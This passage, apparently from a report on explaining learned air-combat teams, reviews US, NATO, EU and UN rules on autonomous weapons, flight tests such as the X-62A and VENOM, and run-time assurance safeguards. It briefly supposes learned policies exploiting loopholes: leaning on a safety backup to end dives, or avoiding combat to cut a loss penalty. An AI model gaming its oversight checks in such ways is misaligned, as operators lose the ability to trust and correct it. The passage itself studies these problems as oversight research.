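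0.8 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.30.

If Blue 1 broke left and right equally often, its chance would be 45 percent whatever the enemy had read. More generally, game theory shows that in a contest between two sides with strictly opposed interests, the best randomised strategy loses nothing when the opponent learns its probabilities. The risk of disclosure therefore depends on how predictable the team is, and most learned policies are not guaranteed to be this well balanced.

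Keeping explanations secret offers only limited protection, because an enemy may find weaknesses without them. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs of the time. It won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo, although it played poorly against human amateurs. An enemy who captured an aircraft and copied its network could train against Blue in the same way. Without a copy, the enemy would have only a few real fights to learn from, and a leaked explanation would be much more useful.

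If an analysis shows that Blue always breaks left, an enemy who obtains it can exploit the habit, but Blue's developers can also use it to fix the problem. This is a reason to guard explanations as closely as the network itself, not to avoid making them. It is harder to let a pilot flying alongside Blue 1 know which way it will turn without revealing this to the enemy. An encrypted data link could announce each turn to the pilot as it begins, but the pilot would have to guess if the enemy jammed the link.

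## What military rules and flight tests require

A military must satisfy its own rules before it can field a team like Blue. The most detailed public rules are American. They require testing and some explanation, but do not specify how much explanation is enough. Flight programmes rely heavily on safeguards that work even if no one can explain the software.

### What the US directive requires

The central document is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. It covers *autonomous* weapons, which can select and engage targets without further human input once a person activates them, and *semi-autonomous* weapons, which engage only targets an operator has selected. One short clause requires the technologies and data sources in these weapons to be "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel".

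The clause requires relevant personnel to be able to explain technologies and data sources, not individual decisions. The directive doesn't define "explainable" or specify who should receive the explanation. How much personnel must be able to explain depends on how serious an unintended engagement, or interference by an outsider, could be. An engineer who can describe the commander's training and inputs might therefore meet the requirement without knowing why Blue 1 broke off its attack.

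The directive requires the display to be readily understandable to trained operators, for example by making clear which actions they have to perform and which the system will perform, and to give transparent feedback on the system's status. A screen that showed "Blue 1: defend" would probably meet these requirements, but it would mislead the operator, because the defend policy receives no data on the enemy behind Blue 1.

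The armed services must also train operators and commanders to understand what the autonomy can and can't do in realistic conditions, including when an enemy acts against it. Behaviour summaries suit this requirement best, but a summary of engagements against enemies that manoeuvre at random, as in the Swiss tests, would not meet it.

The directive repeats the five AI principles the department adopted in 2020: responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Traceability, the principle closest to explanation, means that relevant personnel must have an appropriate understanding of the technology, its development and its operation, supported by auditable methods, data sources and documentation. Governability includes the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

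The testing rules are more specific and require testers to analyse "unanticipated emergent behavior", which describes many tactics that MARL produces. Before an autonomous weapon enters service, senior officials must also verify that developers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. The directive does not name a method for explaining behaviour, but developers would struggle to fix a fault quickly without knowing whether it comes from the reward, the inputs or the training opponents.

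### When a team counts as autonomous

An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding, although the deputy defence secretary can waive this if the military need is urgent. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, and a team like Blue might count as semi-autonomous.

The directive lets an operator select a target group, such as "a particular flight of enemy aircraft", and allows semi-autonomous software to prioritise the selected targets and time the shots. On one reading, a pilot could therefore designate the three Red aircraft as targets and let the learned commander decide which Blue aircraft attacks and when. Every tactic the team uses could then come from a neural network without senior review, though the requirements on explanation, displays and testing would still apply.

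Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argues that people routinely confuse such categories, which can lead to dangerous oversights in deployment. Blue's category would determine whether senior officials ever examined the team.

Software updates raise a similar problem. An approved autonomous weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those the officials approved, but the directive sets no threshold for a substantial difference. The two Swiss commanders, for example, won almost equally often but chose attack at very different rates. Replacing one with the other would be a minor update if reviewers compared only wins, but it might be a different weapon if they compared orders. A behaviour summary of both versions would at least give reviewers something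 to compare.

### A revision in progress

The January 2023 version was still the latest when the Congressional Research Service (2026) described US policy in March 2026. On June 5, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days, by September 3, and annual reviews after that. The department does not appear to have published a new version since.

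The memorandum hints at what an update might emphasise. It requires national security AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, but does not list explainability. *Controllability* means being able to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action. *Steerability* means being able to shape its internal behaviour to pursue given objectives.

A developer could demonstrate both without explaining any order. To demonstrate steerability, it might be enough to raise the penalty for losing an aircraft, retrain the team and show that it loses fewer. But the team might lose fewer because it now avoids fighting altogether. Separate Q-values and a summary of the new tactics would help show whether the change had the intended effect.

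The memorandum is part of a wider push for speed. In January, the Department of War (2026), as the administration now calls the Defense Department, issued an AI strategy under the heading "Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance". A week after the memorandum, US senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked the department how it would limit the risks to American and allied personnel if the revision sped up fielding or shortened testing. Outsiders can do little to judge those risks because the department has disclosed little about how it applies the directive to specific weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

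Congress may write some of the rules into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft defence bill that a Senate committee finished on June 10. The bill would require that operators be able to supervise a system, intervene and take manual control. It would also set up a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, and require records of "target selection data and logic".

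It is unclear what would count as a record of a neural network's logic, because people can't read the logic from the weights and explanations of its decisions may be wrong. The most useful record would contain the weights, the inputs at each decision and the random numbers used, so that an investigator could rerun the decision and apply the best explanation method available at the time.

The draft also relies on the Pentagon's operational test office to check that systems work against adaptive enemies. The Arms Control Association points out that the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two thirds.

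### NATO, the European Union and the United Nations

NATO adopted its principles for the responsible use of AI in October 2021 and revised them in July 2024, according to The Cove, an Australian Army website for professional education. One of the six principles, "explainability and traceability", calls for AI applications to be appropriately understandable and transparent, including through review methods and procedures. Like the American clause, it sets no measurable standard and does not specify who must be able to understand the applications. A developer could cite nearly any method as evidence of compliance, including a saliency map that fails the randomisation test.

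The EU's AI Act sets much more detailed duties, including instructions that allow users of high-risk systems to interpret their output. But it excludes systems that are exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not cover a learned air-combat team, though it could cover a related tool for civil air traffic control. The European Defence Fund has a narrower condition. It will not finance lethal autonomous weapons that allow no meaningful human control over selecting targets and deciding to engage them in strikes against humans.

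A UN expert group under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons has discussed autonomous weapons for years, but the Congressional Research Service notes that countries still have not agreed on a definition. In September 2025, 42 states issued a joint statement in favour of "meaningful human control", while Australia did not sign and prefers a more permissive position, according to The Cove. The group works by consensus, and its mandate ran up to the convention's review conference in November 2026. Its task was to formulate elements of a possible instrument, so even if it fully agreed on them, states would still have to negotiate the instrument itself.

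Human control is a separate requirement from explanation. A supervisor who understood the commander perfectly would still have no control over an order that lasts 0.15 seconds. The supervisor could, however, control which enemies the team may attack, where and for how long. To set those limits sensibly, the supervisor needs to know how the team will probably behave within them, which behaviour summaries and counterfactual tests can help show.

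| Rule | Who must understand | What they must understand | Would a method described so far satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09, design | "Relevant personnel" | Technologies and data sources | Good records of training and inputs probably would, without any explanation of single orders |
| Directive 3000.09, displays | Trained operators | Who does what, and the system's status | The commander's named orders probably would, if the names fit the behaviour |
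| Directive 3000.09, training | Operators and commanders | Capabilities and limits in realistic conditions | Behaviour summaries would help, if they cover capable opponents |
| US principle of traceability | "Relevant personnel" | Technology, development and operation | Mostly a matter of documentation |
| NATO principle | Not specified | The AI application | Probably, because the standard is so loose |
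| EU AI Act | Nobody, for purely military systems | Nothing | Not applicable |
| UN proposals for human control | Those who direct the weapon | Enough to control its effects | Only in part, because control also takes time and a means of intervening |

A developer could probably satisfy most of these rules with explanations that would fail the tests in earlier sections, so reviewers have to push for better ones by asking for specific evidence.

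### What has flown

DARPA started its Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme in 2019 to build trust in autonomy that fights alongside a pilot. After the AlphaDogfight Trials, ACE moved learned agents into the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School modified so experimental software can fly it. The team made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023. In September 2023, an AI-controlled X-62A flew practice dogfights against an F-16 flown by a human pilot. These flights are the clearest public case of machine-learning agents controlling a real fighter in close combat, but the AI side had only one aircraft.

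ACE also tried to measure trust directly. At the University of Iowa, pilots sat in the rear seat of an L-29 jet trainer and worked on a battle-management task while the aircraft manoeuvred. A safety pilot in front carried out an AI's control inputs, so the rear pilot felt as though the AI was flying. Sensors recorded the rear pilot's physiological responses and where their head and eyes were pointed. A pilot who keeps looking up from the task presumably doesn't trust the aircraft much.

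Measuring heart rate and how often pilots look up is better than asking them whether they trust the AI, since people's ratings have proved a poor guide to their understanding. But heart rate also rises under acceleration, and looking up less often shows that a pilot trusts the AI more, not that the trust is deserved. To measure calibration, researchers would have to compare how often pilots look up before good and bad manoeuvres. If a pilot looks up before 30 percent of the good ones and 31 percent of the bad ones, the pilot can't tell them apart.

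In July 2026, DARPA (2026) announced that an AI agent was flying an ordinary F-16 under VENOM, a joint programme with the Air Force. An added kit connects the AI to the flight controls and sensors without changing the jet's core software. A pilot stays in the cockpit, monitors the agent and can switch between human and AI control. The next stage, a programme called Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR), is to use these aircraft to test several agents in live flight before moving to multi-aircraft operations beyond visual range. DARPA's outgoing programme manager acknowledged "many hard questions" about how well combat AI will perform and how far people can trust it.

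The X-62A has begun to use real sensors. D'Urso (2026), in *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*, reports that AI agents used an infrared search-and-track pod to make 27 autonomous intercepts of airborne targets over eight flights in April 2026. The Air Force revealed the tests in August.

This addresses one of the largest omissions in the published simulators, which often supply enemy positions directly. An infrared sensor measures a target's direction well, which is enough for a good ATA, but it measures distance only indirectly. The software has to estimate the target's heading, and therefore AA, from the target's movement. When an explanation attributes a decision to AA, the decision may have depended on an estimate of AA, so an investigator would need both the estimate and the true angle.

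The number of intercepts is still small. Even if every attempt succeeded under similar conditions, 27 successes would show with 95 percent confidence only that the failure rate is below about 11 percent. The result also covers intercepts rather than combat, and only a single aircraft under AI control.

The closest real counterparts to Blue are Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCAs), uncrewed aircraft that the US Air Force wants to fly alongside crewed fighters. In November 2026, *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026) reported that CCAs had flown that autumn in a multi-aircraft formation for the first time and had carried out tactics for air combat beyond visual range. Shield AI's Hivemind software made the formation flight possible.

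This does not prove that MARL now flies real teams. Shield AI has experience with learned policies, since it bought Heron Systems, the winner of the AlphaDogfight Trials, in 2021. But formation flying and standard intercept tactics can also come from written rules and conventional planning, and "AI" can mean any of these. The same caution applies to the VENOM flights, because DARPA's announcement refers to an AI agent without describing how its developers trained it.

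| Aircraft | What it did under AI control | Number of AI-flown aircraft | Public evidence of a learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-62A in ACE, 2022–23 | Close-range practice dogfights | One | Yes |
| X-62A, April 2026 | 27 intercepts with an infrared sensor | One | Unclear |
| VENOM F-16, July 2026 | Flight tests with a pilot monitoring | One | Unclear |
| CCAs, November 2026 | Formation flight and long-range tactics | Several | Unclear |

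If written rules choose the tactics and a learned policy only flies the turns, a reviewer can read the rules and test the policy. If a learned commander chooses the tactics, the file needs everything discussed in earlier sections. According to Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge*, AI systems now routinely fly mock dogfights within visual range, and combat beyond visual range is the next step. At longer range, the outcome depends more on decisions about who attacks whom, so explaining the commander becomes more important.

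### Safeguards that don't need an explanation

Crewed test aircraft carry safety pilots who can take over when the AI does something dangerous, whatever its reason. Uncrewed aircraft have no one on board to do this. The ACE pilots never had to switch the AI off during the 2023 dogfights, but those fights also show the limits of relying on a safety pilot. In nose-to-nose passes, the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they were 1.1 seconds from a collision, barely enough time for a pilot to notice a mistake and correct it.

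Software has to cover such cases. In *run-time assurance*, a simple program checks every command from the AI before the aircraft carries it out. If the command would break a safety limit, a backup controller takes over until the danger has passed. Engineers can analyse the checker and the backup thoroughly, so they don't have to predict everything the neural network might do. The automatic ground-collision system on US F-16s works similarly and can take control from a human pilot about to hit the ground.

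Take a simple limit on height. An aircraft diving at angle θ and speed V loses height while the backup reacts, and more while it pulls out of the dive. If the reaction takes t seconds and the pull-out follows a circle of radius R = V²/a, where a is the acceleration that bends the flight path upwards, the backup must take over at or above the height

h = h₀ + V t sin θ + R(1 − cos θ),

where h₀ is the lowest height allowed. Suppose the aircraft dives at 45° and 250 metres per second, the reaction takes half a second, a is 40 metres per second squared and h₀ is 300 metres. The reaction costs 88 metres and the pull-out 458 metres, so the backup has to take over at about 850 metres. It makes no difference whether the policy was diving after an enemy or because of an error in training.

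This works well for limits that engineers can write as formulas, such as minimum height, distance from other aircraft or the edge of the test range. Nobody has a comparable formula for "don't abandon a teammate". A limit can also be too cautious. If the backup assumed only half the acceleration, it would take over at about 1,300 metres and interrupt many well-judged attacks.

Overrides also complicate explanation. While the backup is flying, the policy doesn't control the aircraft, so an analyst would be wrong to attribute its movements to the policy's inputs. When the policy regains control, the aircraft may be in a position that never occurred in training. Developers can reduce this second problem by training with the limits on, but the policy may then learn to rely on the backup to end its dives.

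Staged testing limits how much can go wrong at once. The ACE team began with defensive manoeuvres, moved on to offensive ones and only then flew nose to nose. VENOM is also staged, starting with a pilot on board and leaving multi-aircraft flights for later. Department of Defense rules also require testing to continue after a weapon enters service, so that later changes don't weaken its critical safety features.

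Flight logs make it possible to learn from failures that still occur. For a learned policy, the log needs to record both the command the network gave and the command the aircraft carried out. Without both, nobody could tell how often the backup had prevented an accident, and a policy that the backup had to correct on every flight would appear as safe as one that needed no correction.

### What the safeguards leave uncovered in a team

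Each of these safeguards is easiest to apply to a single aircraft. A commander with three possible orders for each aircraft can give 27 combinations of orders to three aircraft and 59,049 to ten. Testing each combination 1,000 times from one starting position would take 27,000 simulated runs for three aircraft and 59 million for ten. Some combinations are also very rare. If each aircraft received a defend order 4 percent of the time, independently of the others, all three would receive it together about once in 15,600 sets of orders. In reality, the orders are probably related, with all three aircraft most likely to defend together when the team is already in trouble.

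Safety limits can also work against each other. Suppose Blue 1 and Blue 2 are converging at the same height. If both checkers predict a collision and both backups start a climb, the aircraft will still be converging. Collision-avoidance systems on airliners coordinate over a radio link so that one aircraft climbs and the other descends. A fighter team could do the same, but if the enemy jammed the link, it would need a fixed rule, such as always turning right. Turning right might put Blue 1 in front of Red 2's gun, so someone has to decide in advance whether avoiding a collision or avoiding enemy fire takes priority.

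One override can also affect the rest of the team. The Swiss commander receives data on the nearest friendly aircraft, so when a backup pulls Blue 1 out of a dive, Blue 2's next order may change. An investigator who looked only at Blue 2 could mistake the change for a tactic.

The worked engagement has a fault that none of the limits would catch. The defend policy turns Blue 1 away from Red 1 and towards Red 2. Blue 1 is high enough and far enough from every other aircraft that the checker would not intervene. A safety pilot might notice, but a supervisor on the ground watching three aircraft and the word "defend" probably wouldn't. Comparing the policy's inputs with the information a defending aircraft needs would reveal the fault without any flying.

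Logs need extra care for the same reason. If Blue 2 is flying at 250 metres per second and its position reaches the commander two seconds late, that position is wrong by half a kilometre. An investigator who reconstructs the decision from the true positions will then explain a different decision from the one the commander faced. Each aircraft therefore has to record what data it received and when, using synchronised clocks.

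Directive 3000.09 applies to weapon systems, which people tend to picture as individual aircraft or missiles. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the software connecting many platforms into a "kill chain" should count as a weapon system in its own right. This makes good sense for learned teams, because Blue 1, Blue 2 and Blue 3 could each pass a review even if the commander that coordinates them tended to leave one of them alone with two enemies. Reviewing the commander as well might reveal that tendency.

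### An evidence file

With the following items, a reviewer could make an informed decision about a team like Blue without waiting for more precise rules. The last column refers to teams that fight in simulators, unless it mentions flight.

| | Item | What it should contain | Can present methods supply it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Human role | Who selects targets, who can stop the team, and how long that takes | Yes |
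| 2 | Training record | Rewards, opponents, simulator settings and policy versions | Yes |
| 3 | Input list | What each policy receives, and what it doesn't | Yes |
| 4 | Test results by situation | Wins, losses and rule violations, including against capable opponents that the team never met in training | Yes in simulation, but real flights are still too few |
| 5 | Summary of tactics | What the commander orders and what the aircraft then do, with fidelity for each kind of order | Partly. This works for three orders but not for stick and rudder |
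| 6 | Reasons for selected orders | Attribution and counterfactual tests on orders that the reviewer picks | Partly. The methods exist, but their accuracy for learned air-combat teams is unproven |
| 7 | Priorities | Separate expected rewards for kills, losses and teammates | Partly. The estimates need many runs and can be wrong |
| 8 | Comparison of versions | How tactics changed after each retraining | Yes, for tactics that someone thought to measure |
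| 9 | Safety limits | The formulas, the backup's tests and a log of every override | Yes for height and separation, no for tactical mistakes |
| 10 | Team failures | Dangerous combinations of orders, late data and lost aircraft | Partly. A search can find some but can't show that none remain |
| 11 | Flight comparison | Whether explanations from the simulator still hold with real sensors and aircraft | No, not for a learned team |
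| 12 | Effect on users | Whether pilots predict the team better, and overrule it at the right times, when they have the explanations | No |

The first three items take almost no effort to supply and need no explanation method. Several of the faults found in this subject were also in these items, such as the missing data on the opponent's health in Lockheed's agent and on Red 2 in the worked engagement. A developer who can't supply them should not proceed to a flight test.

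For item 6, the reviewer should choose the orders after the developer has fixed the explanation method. A random sample of 50 orders would contain only about two defend orders, so the reviewer could choose a sample of 50 that includes 20. The reviewer would also want the planted-rule test run on a commander of the same design.

Any file will have gaps, and how much they matter depends on the use. For a war game, items 2 to 5 might be enough, because a wrong explanation would waste some time and people might learn a bad lesson from it. A sparring partner in live training also needs the safety limits and enough flight evidence to trust those limits. An armed team needs the whole file, and nobody could currently fill in items 11 and 12.

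The planned AIR flights would be a good opportunity to start on both. Pilots already sit in the VENOM cockpits to monitor the AI, so researchers could run a prediction study with them during flights with several aircraft and check their predictions against the flight logs.
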